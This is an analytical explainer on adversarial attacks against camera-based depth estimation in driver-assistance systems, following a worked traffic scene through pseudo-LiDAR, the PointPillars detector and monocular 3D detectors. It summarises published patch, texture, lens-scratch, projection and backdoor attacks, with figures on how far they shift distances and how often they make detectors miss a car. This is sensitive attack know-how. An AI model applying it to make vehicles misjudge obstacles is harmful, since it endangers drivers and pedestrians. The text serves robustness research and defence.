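# How attacked depth estimates affect monocular 3D detection, obstacle distance and braking

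## From a camera image to a braking decision

In monocular depth estimation, a neural network takes a single camera image and outputs a depth map, in which each pixel's value is the predicted distance from the camera to whatever that pixel shows. Cars that drive with cameras alone depend on distance estimates of this kind because they have no radar or laser scanner (LiDAR) to measure distance. Three common assistance functions also depend on such estimates when a camera is their only sensor. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) adjusts speed to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead, forward collision warning (FCW) alerts the driver when the software predicts a collision, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes without the driver.

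An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to the image, or to something the camera records, that makes the network output a wrong value. Much of the research only compares the depth map before and after the attack and reports the difference in metres. Before the car brakes, however, the software must also find the obstacle, estimate its position, track it from frame to frame, calculate how fast the gap is closing and compare the result with a threshold. These later steps may leave the distance error unchanged, increase it, or reduce or remove it.

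### The running scene

To make the stages comparable, this section uses one traffic scene with fixed numbers. The driver's own car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a straight, flat road. The vehicle directly ahead in the same lane (the lead vehicle) is 30 m away and travels at 10 m/s. It is 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. The camera sits 1.65 m above the road and records 20 frames a second.

The range is the system's estimate of the distance from the camera to the obstacle, and the closing speed is the rate at which the range shrinks. With correct estimates, the range is 30 m and the closing speed is 10 m/s, so the range falls by half a metre per frame and would reach zero after 3 seconds without braking. Under the standard attack, the range is 42 m when the true distance is 30 m.

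The pixel calculations use a camera focal length of 720 pixels, close to the value for KITTI. KITTI is a widely used dataset of driving images from Karlsruhe, with distances measured by laser scanner.

### Why one image does not fix distance

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. A 1:10 model of the car ahead, held at the right height 3 m from the lens, would cover the same pixels as the real car at 30 m. No calculation on the pixels alone can separate the two cases, so a network has to rely on regularities learned from other images. *DepthCues* (2024), a benchmark for large vision models, tests six cues that people also use: elevation in the image, light and shadow, occlusion, perspective (parallel lines, such as lane markings, converge with distance), size and texture gradient.

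For an obstacle on a road, two of these cues lead to a distance by simple geometry. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, set out both. Apparent size gives

Z = f × H / h

where Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the true height of the object and h its height in the image. The lead vehicle, 1.5 m high and 30 m away, is 36 pixels tall. The formula only works if the network has recognised the object as a car and has learned how tall cars are. Position on the road gives

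Z = f × Y / (y − y_h)

where Y is the height of the camera, y the image row in which the tyres meet the road and y_h the row of the horizon. This needs no knowledge of the object, but it assumes flat ground and a known camera angle. In the running scene the tyres touch the road 39.6 rows below the horizon. At 42 m they would do so 28.3 rows below it, so the whole of the standard attack corresponds to a mistake of about 11 pixel rows.

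To find out which formula describes the networks better, van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into KITTI images and varied their size and position separately. In all four networks they tested, the distance estimates still roughly followed the car's distance when only its position changed, but stayed the same when only its size changed. This is surprising, because most people would guess that a smaller car in the picture is farther away.

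Because the networks rely on position, their distance estimates depend on the horizon, which they tracked poorly. In ordinary KITTI images the horizon moves by a few pixels as the car pitches on its suspension, and the depth maps of MonoDepth, one of the four, reflected only about 60% of that movement. Suppose braking tips the car's nose down and shifts the image up by 10 rows. If 4 of those rows go uncorrected, the second formula puts the lead vehicle at about 33 m instead of 30 m, even without an attack.

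The contact line between car and road also affects whether an obstacle appears in the depth map at all. In the preprint of the study, van Dijk and de Croon removed parts of a car from an image and ran MonoDepth on the result. When only the bottom and side edges remained, the network still filled in nearly the whole car. Without the bottom edge, the depth map contained two separate thin objects.

*How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, a follow-up, repeats the tests on DPT, a newer depth network built on the transformer architecture. DPT still relies on the ground contact point, but less than MonoDepth does, and it follows changes in camera pitch better. It also makes some use of apparent size, though size alone still did not give it a usable distance. DPT had a larger and more varied training set than MonoDepth, so the improvement may come from the data rather than the architecture.

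### Three designs

A system can estimate distance from these cues in several ways, and the method determines what form an error can take in later stages.

One design uses the depth map. The software uses each pixel's depth to place a point in space along that pixel's line of sight, producing a 3D point cloud known as pseudo-LiDAR. A detector designed for laser-scanner data then puts a 3D box around the points it classifies as a car, and the distance to the box becomes the range. The rear of the lead vehicle covers about 43 by 36 pixels, so one range depends on roughly 1,500 separate distance values.

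A monocular 3D detector is a network that outputs 3D boxes around objects from one camera image, without using a depth map or point cloud. Each box comes with a single estimated distance. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on depth networks and on detectors of this type, including FCOS3D and PGD.

In the third design, a network outputs the lead vehicle's range and speed directly. openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, works this way. In the depth map and box designs, a later stage usually estimates speed from range, often with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a motion prediction with each new measurement. A range error that develops over several frames therefore causes a speed error too. When one network outputs both quantities, speed is not calculated from range, so an attack could in principle disturb one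 more than the other.

It is harder to establish which of these designs a production car of 2025 or 2026 uses, because manufacturers publish little about their software. Papers on attacks tend to name Tesla. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, cite company presentations as evidence that Tesla has explored per-pixel depth for its Autopilot. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches*, write that Tesla has integrated it. Presentations from the start of the decade are weak evidence about a current car. Since early 2024 Tesla has described its driving software as a network trained end to end, from camera video to driving commands, and such a network need not produce an explicit distance that an outsider could inspect. openpilot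 is easier to check because its code is public. Researchers still use both depth maps and box detectors, and the 2026 experiments of He and colleagues, for example, cover three networks of each type.

### What attackers can change, and by how much

An attacker can alter the image data, the obstacle's surface, the surrounding scene or the lens. Published errors vary widely in size across these attacks, partly because the experiments differ so much.

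Altering the image data produces the largest depth errors. In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) altered KITTI images to increase the estimated depth of chosen cars, pedestrians and riders while keeping the rest of the depth map nearly the same. On the most vulnerable of their four networks, the mean estimate for these objects rose from 20.8 m to 79.8 m. They also used hard-to-see changes to shift the estimated depth of a single car at 11.4 m down to 4.4 m or up to 80.8 m.

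Those figures come from attacks that use the network's internals. When Zhang and colleagues took images made to attack one network and tested them on another, the mean estimate never exceeded 35.5 m and mostly stayed below 28 m. A more basic reservation is that someone who can rewrite pixels inside the car's computer may well be able to overwrite the range itself, and would then have little need for an adversarial image.

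Changes to the obstacle's surface avoid that problem. In the 3D²Fool attack, Zheng and colleagues covered a whole simulated vehicle with a printed texture and placed the camera 3 to 15 m away. The mean depth error was 12.75 m on Monodepth2, a standard depth network from 2019, but only 2.24 m on Robustdepth, whose training included simulated bad weather. In a physical test, they wrapped a 1:24 model of a Tesla and measured errors of a little over 10 m on Monodepth2. The physical result should be read with some caution because the network learned distances from full-size traffic.

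Smaller patches can also affect depth estimates across the whole vehicle. For a car with a mean depth of 6.77 m, Zhao and colleagues report a mean error of 19.17 m from a patch that increases the estimate. Their patch for the opposite direction brought it down to 5.05 m. In the same comparison, patches from earlier work produced errors between 1.45 m and 16.68 m.

These results from 2020 and 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, because the networks are old and much of the testing used edited images or a simulator. The weakness remains, however. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) projected light onto objects in a 1:12 model of a room. The networks they tested included the small version of Depth Anything v2, which is much more recent. In the attacked depth estimate, most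 of a locker appeared to be as far away as the wall behind it. They give no error in metres, and the projected pattern is plainly visible.

The clearest example of an attack on the surrounding scene is AdvRM, an earlier attack that He and colleagues describe. It disguises its pattern as a road marking and leaves the target vehicle untouched. A network that uses the position cue, estimating distance from where a car meets the road, is vulnerable to changes in the road.

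He and colleagues studied scratches on a camera's lens or protective cover. A bright light, such as the headlights of the target vehicle, scatters at the scratch and leaves a streak across the image. Without such a light, the scratch has almost no effect. With the target's lights off, the mean change in estimated depth on the network md4all was 0.1%. On nuScenes, another large driving dataset, scratches optimised for a given sequence moved depth estimates by up to 32% of the true distance toward the camera or 36% away from it. Each of these two figures is an average for a different network at night. The shifts in the box detectors were much smaller, below 9%.

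In the 36% case, the network already overestimated depth by about 3% on clean images, so the two errors together would make a car 30 m away appear to be about 41.6 m away. An estimate of 42 m is therefore near the upper end of what the standard attack achieved on recorded images.

In tests with a real scratched cover and a real approaching car, the strongest case of the car appearing farther away moved the estimated distance from roughly 20 m to roughly 26 m, a factor of 1.3. The 20 m is the estimate from a clean camera beside the scratched one, because He and colleagues had no laser measurement outdoors. They put their physical shifts at about 4.7 m by day and 7.0 m at night, compared with 2.7 m for an earlier optical attachment and a little over 10 m for two attacks on the scene or the vehicle. They warn that this comparison is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

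### Four kinds of error

A far error makes an obstacle seem farther away than it is, and a near error makes it seem nearer. An error's effect on later stages depends on both its direction and how it varies across the object and over time. In the formulas below, R is the true distance and M is the system's estimate.

A **scale error** multiplies every range reading of the object by the same factor:

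M = s × R

The error is far if s is greater than 1 and near if s is less than 1.

An **offset error** adds the same number of metres to every range reading of the object:

M = R + b

It is far if b is positive and near if b is negative.

A **distortion error** shifts different parts of one object by different amounts:

M_i = R_i + e_i

Here i labels a point on the object, and the shift e_i varies from point to point. The object's estimated distance is too large if the shifts are positive on average and too small if they are negative on average.

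A **drifting error** grows or shrinks from frame to frame:

M(t) = R(t) + b(t)

In the far form b(t) rises over time, so that the estimate moves outward relative to the truth. In the near form it falls.

The table shows each kind in the running scene. The true distance is 30 m at the start and 20 m one second later.

| Error | Far form: estimate at the start, then after 1 s | Near form: estimate at the start, then after 1 s |
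|---|---|---|
| Scale | s = 1.4: 42 m, then 28 m | s = 0.7: 21 m, then 14 m |
| Offset | b = +12 m: 42 m, then 32 m | b = −9 m: 21 m, then 11 m |
| Distortion | half of the car's rear +12 m, half correct: 42 m and 30 m, then 32 m and 20 m | half of the car's rear −9 m, half correct: 21 m and 30 m, then 11 m and 20 m |
| Drifting | b from 0 to +12 m: 30 m, then 32 m | b from 0 to −9 m: 30 m, then 11 m |

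The standard attack changes the estimated distance from 30 m to 42 m. This fits both the scale row, as a factor of 1.4, and the offset row, as an addition of 12 m. The two versions can't be distinguished from a single frame, but one second later their estimates differ by 4 m, so both are needed from here on.

The far drift is the unusual case in the table because the estimated distance rises from 30 m to 32 m while the lead vehicle comes 10 m closer. The software therefore estimates that the vehicle is pulling away, although the error started at zero and has only just reached 12 m.

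An error with a fixed scale factor counts as a scale error even though it shrinks in metres as the cars approach each other, from 12 m to 8 m in the table. This report calls an error "drifting" only when neither the factor nor the number of metres stays fixed. A scale error can also stretch a vehicle. A factor of 1.4 moves the front of the lead vehicle (34 m away) by 13.6 m and its rear by 12 m, so the 4 m car appears 5.6 m long. "Distortion" means the error that remains after fitting the best single factor or single addition.

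Real attacks seldom fit into just one row. The locker in Kusakabe and colleagues' study is a case of distortion, because its edges kept their depth while the area between them was given the depth of the wall. The scratched cover in the study by He and colleagues produced an error closer to a drift. The effect was concentrated between about 15 m and 30 m and was strongest near 20 m, so the depth error for a car driving toward the camera would grow and then shrink.

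Designs differ in which kinds of depth error they can pass on. A depth map holds many distances for one vehicle, and these can be distorted in any pattern. A 3D box has only one distance, as does openpilot's estimate of the lead vehicle. A distorted image may well change that distance, but the next stage receives only a single value that is too large or too small.

### What a mean error in metres conceals

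Most papers on attacks report the effect as a mean depth error over the target's pixels, but a braking system could respond quite differently to errors with the same mean. For example, if a car is 30 m away and the mean absolute error is 12 m, the whole car may be estimated at 42 m or at 18 m, because an absolute value drops the sign. Either estimate fits a scale error and an offset error equally well. Alternatively, half of the car's pixels may be correct while the other half are at 54 m. If the mean also covers a second of video, the error may have started at zero and ended at 24 m.

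The 12.75 m figure from Zheng and colleagues, an average of absolute differences, shows the difficulty on real data. They also report that 49.6% of the vehicle's pixels had an error of 10 m or more. The rest had errors below 10 m, so the affected pixels must average more than 15 m. The two figures don't show where the affected pixels lie. At one extreme, half of every car could be badly wrong, which is distortion; at the other, the whole car could be badly wrong in half of the images and nearly right in the rest. The example depth maps in the paper show almost the entire vehicle affected, which favours the second reading, at least for those images.

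He and colleagues keep the sign, which is an improvement. But for depth networks, they average over the rectangle around the target, so a vehicle with one half at 42 m and the other at 30 m gets the same score as one uniformly at 36 m. The rectangle also includes some road and background pixels.

Averages over the whole image are even worse for this purpose. The lead vehicle's rear covers about 0.3% of the pixels in a 1242 by 375 KITTI image. If the standard attack changes only those pixels, the mean depth error over the image rises by 4 cm.

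Research on evaluating depth networks in general has found related problems. In *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) altered correct depth maps in controlled ways and measured how much the usual metrics changed. The metrics hardly changed when smooth surfaces became bumpy, a distortion that can also occur on the back of a car. *What the Averages Hide* (2026) separates scale from structure (the relative geometry of the scene). For each image it takes the factor that best aligns the predicted depth with the true depth, which earlier evaluations computed and discarded. For the lead vehicle under the standard attack, this factor would be 30/42, or about 0.71. But the method works on whole images, so evaluating an attack on one car would require applying it to that car's pixels alone.

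*What the Averages Hide* also compares logarithms of the factor, so that half the true distance and twice the true distance count as equally wrong. Measured in metres, near attacks nearly always look weak, because a near error cannot exceed the distance to the obstacle, while a far error has no limit. Zhao and colleagues' near patch moved the estimate by only 1.7 m, from 6.77 m to 5.05 m, but that is a factor of 1.34, close to the factor of 1.4 by which the standard attack shifts the lead vehicle.

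## Pseudo-LiDAR: what a wrong depth map does to the point cloud

*Pseudo-LiDAR from Visual Depth Estimation* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2018) proposed turning depth maps into point clouds so that detectors designed for laser scanners could run on camera images.

Wang and colleagues argued mainly that detectors work better when depth estimates are given as a point cloud instead of a depth map. Two neighbouring pixels at the edge of a car in a depth map can show points tens of metres apart, and a network that slides filters across the map mixes them, whereas neighbouring points in a point cloud really are close together. A car also has the same size at every distance in a point cloud. They gave one detector, AVOD, the same depth estimates in both forms. On KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, its average precision was 6.6% with depth as extra image channels and 37.9% with a point cloud seen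 from above. Average precision runs from 0 to 100% and rises as a detector finds more of the cars and reports fewer false ones. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the total volume the two boxes covered.

Those depth estimates came from a pair of cameras. AVOD scored 17.2% with depth from a single camera and 73.5% with a real laser scanner.

### Back-projection

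A simple camera maps a point that lies X metres to the side and Z metres ahead to the pixel column u, where u − cx = f × X / Z. Here cx is the column at the centre of the image, and f is again the focal length. The same holds for the pixel row v and the vertical position Y. Solving for the position gives

X = (u − cx) × Z / f

Y = (v − cy) × Z / f

where Y counts downward from the camera. If the camera is level, cy is the row of the horizon, and the second equation is the earlier formula for position on the road, solved for Y instead of Z.

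An attack on the depth network changes only one input to these equations, the depth Z. If the predicted depth is k times the true depth, X and Y are also k times their true values. The point therefore moves along its viewing ray, the straight line from the camera through the true position.

A point moved by a wrong depth estimate still projects onto the pixel it came from, so the attacked point cloud looks correct when drawn over the camera image. The error shows only from above or from the side. *Monocular 3D Object Detection with Pseudo-LiDAR Point Cloud* (2019) notes that noisy depth makes an object's size hard to predict, and corrects the 3D box by requiring its projection to fit the object's outline in the image. Attacked depth weakens this safeguard, because a car that is 1.4 times too far away and 1.4 times too large still fits the outline perfectly.

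### The lead vehicle, 12 m too far away

In the running scene, the rear of the lead vehicle covers 43.2 pixel columns. At the correct distance of 30 m, its width is 43.2 × 30 / 720 = 1.8 m. At the incorrect distance of 42 m, the same columns give a width of 2.52 m. The tyres meet the road 39.6 rows below the horizon, which puts them 2.31 m below the camera at 42 m. The road is 1.65 m below the camera, so the point cloud places the tyres 0.66 m underground.

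The table also includes two near errors. Its last column is for a second car, driving 3.5 m to the side at the same true distance.

| Estimated distance | Factor k | Width | Height | Tyres relative to the road | Roof above the road | Sideways position of the second car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m (correct) | 1 | 1.80 m | 1.50 m | 0 | 1.50 m | 3.50 m |
| 42 m | 1.4 | 2.52 m | 2.10 m | 0.66 m below | 1.44 m | 4.90 m |
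| 21 m | 0.7 | 1.26 m | 1.05 m | 0.50 m above | 1.55 m | 2.45 m |
| 15 m | 0.5 | 0.90 m | 0.75 m | 0.83 m above | 1.58 m | 1.75 m |

A depth error shifts the bottom of the car up or down but hardly changes the height of the roof. The roof is almost level with the camera, so its viewing ray runs nearly parallel to the road. Overestimating the depth produces a large car sunk into the road, and underestimating it produces a small car floating above the road.

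The error also shows in the surrounding road. In the pixel columns that the car occupies, the visible road ends at 30 m, where the tyres touch it. If the car's points move to 42 m, the 12 m of ground in front of it has no points. A laser scanner facing a real car at 42 m would have recorded road right up to its tyres. Software could check for such gaps, or for vehicles whose lowest points lie below the road, but this would fail if the attack also changed the road's depth.

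### Sideways errors

The lead vehicle is directly ahead, so a depth error leaves it centred in the lane. The second car appears 84 columns to the side of the image centre. If the network estimates half the car's true depth, back-projection puts it 1.75 m to the side instead of 3.5 m. With lanes 3.5 m wide, the middle of the car then lies on the boundary of the camera vehicle's lane, and its inner edge reaches about 45 cm into that lane. Underestimating depth can make a car in the next lane appear to be an obstacle, depending on how the software assigns vehicles to lanes.

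The same problem affects the lead vehicle in a curve. If the curve has a radius of 200 m, the centre of the lane is 2.25 m to the side of the camera's axis at 30 m ahead and 4.41 m to the side at 42 m. A lead vehicle at 30 m that is estimated to be at 42 m is placed 3.15 m to the side, 1.26 m from the centre of the lane at that distance. This is still inside the lane, but a slightly larger error or a tighter curve would move the estimate out of it.

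Zhao and colleagues found that their patches could move a vehicle forward or back in the depth map but could hardly move it sideways, for example two metres to the left. They suggest that camouflage over the whole vehicle might work where patches failed. The geometry makes this unlikely, because changing the depth of a car directly ahead only moves its points along rays that run straight forward. To make the car appear two metres to the left, an attack would have to assign a car's depth to pixels that show the empty road beside it.

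### A car in two pieces

Suppose instead that the depth map places only the left half of the car's rear at 42 m and leaves the right half at 30 m. The point cloud then contains two flat pieces, 12 m apart and both narrower than a car. The nearer piece is 0.9 m wide and the farther one is 1.26 m wide.

Depth networks rarely produce such a clean break. They tend to output intermediate distances near the boundary, and back-projection turns these into a trail of points between the two pieces. If the transition is four pixel columns wide, about 144 points will be scattered over 12 m of road. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect without an attack by blurring a correct-looking depth map once, with a 51 by 51 pixel averaging filter, and converting it to a point cloud. The blurring stretched the cars so much that locating them became practically impossible.

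If a horizontal split moves only the upper half of the rear to 42 m, the lower half remains at 30 m as an object 0.75 m high, while the upper half floats between 0.39 m and 1.44 m above the road. An attack could also give each pixel the depth of whatever lies behind the car, which Zhao and colleagues tested as a separate mode called "Disappear". On the lead vehicle, the pixels at the tyres would stay at 30 m, those halfway up would move to 55 m and those at the roof to 330 m, so all of the car's points would lie flat on the road.

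In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, this mode had a mean depth error of 9.5 to 11.7 m, compared with about 19 m for the mode that moves the car as far away as possible. Despite its smaller error, it could well be the stronger attack against a detector that looks for upright objects, because nothing upright would be left.

The effect on braking depends on which pieces of the car the detector finds. If the depth map places half the car too far away, software that brakes for the nearest object in the lane would be unaffected, provided the detector still drew a box around the other half at 30 m. An error that places half the car too close would be more likely to affect braking, because the displaced half would be the nearest object.

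### How PointPillars finds a car

The design of PointPillars, a widely used detector (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018), shows why a point cloud of this kind can make a detector miss an object entirely. PointPillars divides the ground into square cells 16 cm wide and groups all the points above each cell into a vertical column, called a pillar. A small network summarises each pillar as 64 numbers. Laid out on the grid, these numbers form an image of the scene from above, which a standard image network searches for cars.

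The search starts from anchors, which are template boxes placed at regular positions on the ground. The car anchor is 1.6 m wide, 3.9 m long and 1.5 m high, and its underside is at about road level. For each anchor, the network outputs a score for whether a car is present and corrections to the box's position, size and direction. If no anchor near the car gets a high enough score, the network produces no box for that car, however good the corrections are.

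During training, an anchor counts as a car if it overlaps a labelled car by more than 60% as seen from above, or if no other anchor overlaps that car more. Otherwise, an anchor with less than 45% overlap counts as background. A well-placed anchor would overlap the real lead vehicle by 87%, but only by 44% if the vehicle were enlarged by a factor of 1.4 in both directions, to 2.52 by 5.6 m. The best anchor would still count as a car, but the drop in overlap gives an idea of how poorly the enlarged car matches the anchor's size.

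Height isn't used in this matching, but it affects the score because the height of every point is an input to the network. During training, Lang and colleagues randomly shifted the labelled cars, mostly by a few tenths of a metre, to make the network more tolerant. A car 0.66 m below the road is therefore displaced further than most of the training examples.

PointPillars might still detect the lead vehicle at 42 m. An object 2.5 m wide and 2.1 m high is roughly the size of a van, and Lang and colleagues report that PointPillars often mistakes vans for cars. If it made that mistake here, it would place a box at about 42 m, keeping almost all of the range error. With k = 2, the car would appear 3.6 m wide, which is wider than any ordinary road vehicle.

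Larger errors can remove the points before the network receives them. For cars, PointPillars keeps only points up to 70.4 m ahead and no more than 3 m below the scanner. KITTI's scanner is about 1.73 m above the road, so the lower limit is 1.27 m below the road surface. The lead vehicle's tyres fall below that limit once k exceeds about 1.77, and at k = 2.35 the whole car is beyond the far limit. The mean estimate of 79.8 m that Zhang and colleagues reached on their weakest depth network would also be out of range, so this detector would lose the target.

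### Ordinary depth errors

Pseudo-LiDAR detectors already struggle with the errors of unattacked depth networks, and these failures give some hints about attacks. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (2019) identified the depth of faraway objects as the main weakness of the approach. Part of its remedy was a very sparse laser scanner, whose few exact distances correct the depth of neighboring pixels, but a camera-only car has no such reference.

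A lower average depth error doesn't always improve detection. Wang and colleagues replaced one stereo network with a better one, which reduced the error on a standard depth test from 4.32% to 1.86%. AVOD's average precision rose only from 26.2% to 27.4%, and the average precision of a second detector, Frustum PointNet, fell from 29.2% to 26.7%. They suspect that a few extreme errors in the better network's output are responsible. AVOD sorts points into cells before processing them, which reduces the effect of such outliers, while Frustum PointNet works on the points directly.

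*A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) similarly found that, under deliberate attacks on laser data, detectors that use cells, as PointPillars does, resisted shifted points better than detectors that process points directly. But the example shifts in that study were 10 cm, which is less than the width of one pillar. Using cells does not protect against an error of 12 m, which moves a point across 75 pillars.

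In *Systematic Evaluation of Depth Backbones and Semantic Cues*, Ajadalu (2026) compared two depth networks without attacks, training a separate PointRCNN detector on the output of each. NeWCRFs, which is specialised for driving scenes, and Depth Anything V2 placed almost the same share of cars within 1.5 m of the labelled distance (38.6% and 38.7% at up to 40 m). But for the easiest cars, with a required overlap of 50%, average precision was 26.9% with NeWCRFs and 22.0% with Depth Anything V2. Ajadalu concludes that a roughly correct distance is not enough and that the shape of the point cloud matters.

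The distance figures overstate the error because KITTI's label gives the distance to the middle of a car, while the camera sees its rear. For a 4 m car seen from behind, a perfect depth map would give a distance 2 m shorter than the label and would count as wrong.

Ajadalu also removed most of the road and background from the point cloud and kept denser points on the cars. For the easiest cars, at the stricter overlap of 70%, average precision fell from 11.9% to 3.9%. PointRCNN evidently uses the ground around a car to place the box, so the empty strip in front of the displaced lead vehicle could also affect detection, although nobody seems to have tested its effect separately.

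Average precision may not translate directly into safety, because a slightly misplaced box can score no better than a missing one. A 4 m long box that is otherwise perfect fails the 70% overlap test if it is 0.71 m too far away. For braking, detecting a car a metre too far away is a minor error, while missing it is a serious one.

### What a patch did to PointPillars

The most direct evidence on attacked pseudo-LiDAR comes from *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches* (2022). Cheng, Liang and colleagues designed a patch that makes a vehicle appear farther away and tested its effect on the 3D detector PointPillars. They pasted a car with the patch into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m away, which they give as the braking distance at 25 mph (about 40 km/h). Without the patch, PointPillars detected the car in all 100 scenes.

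| Depth network | Mean depth error, patch on 1/9 of the rear | Detections lost, patch on 1/9 | Detections lost, patch on 2/9 | Detections lost, patch on 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 16.84 m | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| DepthHints | 15.23 m | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Manydepth | 6.31 m | 98% | 100% | 100% |

An error of 6 m was enough to lose nearly every detection, and another 10 m made little difference. Manydepth had by far the smallest depth error and the highest rate of lost detections, but the gap in lost detections was only three to five cases in 100 scenes. That could be chance, so it isn't evidence that a smaller error does more damage.

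Back-projection makes this less surprising. At 7 m, an error of 6.31 m gives k = 1.9. If k were the same across the whole car, a car 1.8 m wide would become 3.4 m wide and its tyres would be about 1.5 m underground. The Monodepth2 error gives k = 3.4, which would put the tyres 4 m underground. PointPillars' usual height limits would then remove the lower half of the car before it reached the network.

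In practice the errors were uneven. On Monodepth2, 65% of the vehicle's pixels were off by 10 m or more. Cheng and colleagues describe the resulting point cloud as severely distorted, so the detector received a car that was misshapen as well as oversized. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of shape and size.

The road test used a BMW X1 with a printed patch stuck on it and an iPhone 11 as the camera, following 7 to 10 m behind. It covered three routes, each driven once without the patch and once with it. The analysis used Monodepth2 and PointPillars on five frames per second of video.

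| Route | Detected without patch | Detected with patch | Mean depth error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 469 of 477 frames (98.32%) | 45 of 468 frames (9.62%) | 6.73 m |
| 2 | 354 of 412 frames (85.92%) | 11 of 408 frames (2.70%) | 8.92 m |
| 3 | 348 of 402 frames (86.57%) | 10 of 402 frames (2.49%) | 7.68 m |
| All | 1,171 of 1,291 frames (90.70%) | 66 of 1,278 frames (5.16%) | 7.77 m |

Without the patch, the mean depth error was 0.64 m. The true distance was calculated from the car's known height and its height in the image, which is accurate enough at this range. In the patched drives, PointPillars detected the car in about one frame out of 19. If the detections were evenly spaced, they would come four seconds apart, longer than the three seconds before impact in the running example. This does not account for a tracker, which might keep following the car between detections.

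### How far the result carries

Cheng and colleagues count an attack as successful only if PointPillars detects the car without the patch and misses it with the patch. They don't specify how far a box can be from the car's true position and still count as a detection, so some of the cars counted as missed could in principle have had a box in the wrong place. With the patch present, PointPillars still detected the car in two to seven of the 100 scenes with the smallest patch and in 66 frames on the road, but the paper doesn't report the distances to those boxes. In these cases, a braking system would have followed the car using a distance that might have been wrong.

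According to the supplement, PointPillars trained on laser data does not work well on pseudo-LiDAR, because the density and distribution of the points differ. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained it from scratch on point clouds that they made from KITTI images with Monodepth2. They used the same detector for all three depth networks, so in the tests with DepthHints and Manydepth it received point clouds from networks that were not used in its training. It still worked on these when there was no patch, but it may have had less margin for error, which could be one reason for Manydepth's 98%.

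They report a mean average precision of 61.04% on cars for the trained detector, close to the 63.49% they cite for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, but they give no overlap threshold. Ajadalu's best result is 10.5% for moderately difficult cars at 70% overlap, and Wang and colleagues' best single-camera result under the same conditions is 18.5%, so the 61.04% probably comes from a more lenient test. This matters little for a car 7 m away, which is easy to detect, but at 30 m the detector may well have missed more cars even without an attack.

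The result is hard to apply to the running scene, mainly because of distance. On the road, an error of 7.77 m at 7 to 10 m means k was roughly 1.8 to 2.1, much higher than the standard attack's 1.4. In a separate test on Monodepth2, Cheng and colleagues moved the car to distances of up to 35 m. The depth error shrank with distance but stayed above 3 m. With an error of 3 m at 30 m, k would be only 1.1, and the lead vehicle would be 2 m wide with its tyres 17 cm below the road. Its size and height would not stand out much, and a detector might well find it, about 3 m too far away. Cheng and colleagues did not test detection at these distances.

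### Later attacks and a hardened depth network

Later research has mostly measured the depth map itself. In a physical test with a car at 7 m, the "Further" and "Disappear" patches of Zhao et al. both caused depth errors of more than 7 m. The objects that Kusakabe et al. made partly vanish would leave fragments in a point cloud, like the two-piece car. He et al. also attacked box detectors, but separately from the depth networks. The figures from Cheng et al. are therefore still the main source on how an attacked depth map affects pseudo-LiDAR boxes, although the depth networks they tested are now old.

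*BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer type of attack, a backdoor in depth networks. The network learns a hidden response from manipulated training data, and a trigger in the image later activates it. The researchers changed the depth of one whole object in that data and filled in the area around it. If the network reproduces this change faithfully, the car moves in one piece, as in the calculation for 42 m, and a misplaced box becomes more plausible than a missing one.

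Defences have also concentrated on depth. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) trained Monodepth2 further on attacked images. This reduced the mean depth error from 6.08 m to 0.25 m under an attack that altered up to a tenth of the object's image. For a car at 7 m, an error of 0.25 m would put the tyres only 6 cm below the road, which should have little effect on PointPillars. Under the strongest attack in the study, the error fell from 17.10 m to 3.46 m, which for a car at 7 m still gives k = 1.5.

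There is some disagreement about how much accuracy this protection loses on unattacked images. In the study, the mean error on unattacked KITTI images rose only slightly, from 2.13 m to 2.16 m. Zhao and colleagues, who tried an earlier hardened network from the same line of research, report considerable errors on unattacked images. Their evidence is a set of example depth maps, so the measured average deserves more weight, but an average over whole images could hide errors on individual cars.

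### Finding the car in the image first

Cheng and colleagues point out that the patched car remains detectable in the camera image, even when its point cloud is unrecognisable. They suggest combining the image and the point cloud, and Frustum PointNet already does so. It finds the car in the image, then takes all points in the wedge of space behind that part of the image and fits a 3D box to them.

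A depth attack only moves points along their viewing rays, so it can't push them out of this wedge. Frustum PointNet would still receive all of the lead vehicle's points, along with the class "car". It seems more likely than PointPillars to output a box, but the box would probably be near 42 m. Cheng and colleagues concede that combining the sources does not correct the depth. The same wrong depth map could therefore make one detector miss the car and another report it 12 m too far away.

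## Monocular 3D detectors: how the distance of a box is estimated and attacked

For each object in the image, a monocular 3D detector outputs a class, a confidence score, the size and heading of a 3D box, the pixel where the box's centre appears, and a single estimated distance. It places the centre on the viewing ray through that pixel, at that distance.

A distance error enlarges the car in pseudo-LiDAR but not in these detectors, because the network estimates size and distance separately. If a detector places the lead vehicle 12 m too far away but gets everything else right, the box is still 1.8 m wide and 4 m long, whereas the pseudo-LiDAR car grew to 2.52 by 5.6 m. The box sinks 34 cm into the road, compared with 66 cm for the pseudo-LiDAR car. The error is also visible in the camera image, where the rear of the box would appear 26 pixels tall on a car that is 36 pixels tall. The displaced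 points of a pseudo-LiDAR car would still cover the car exactly.

Measured to the centre of the box, as in most benchmarks, the lead vehicle is 32 m away.

### Predicting the distance directly

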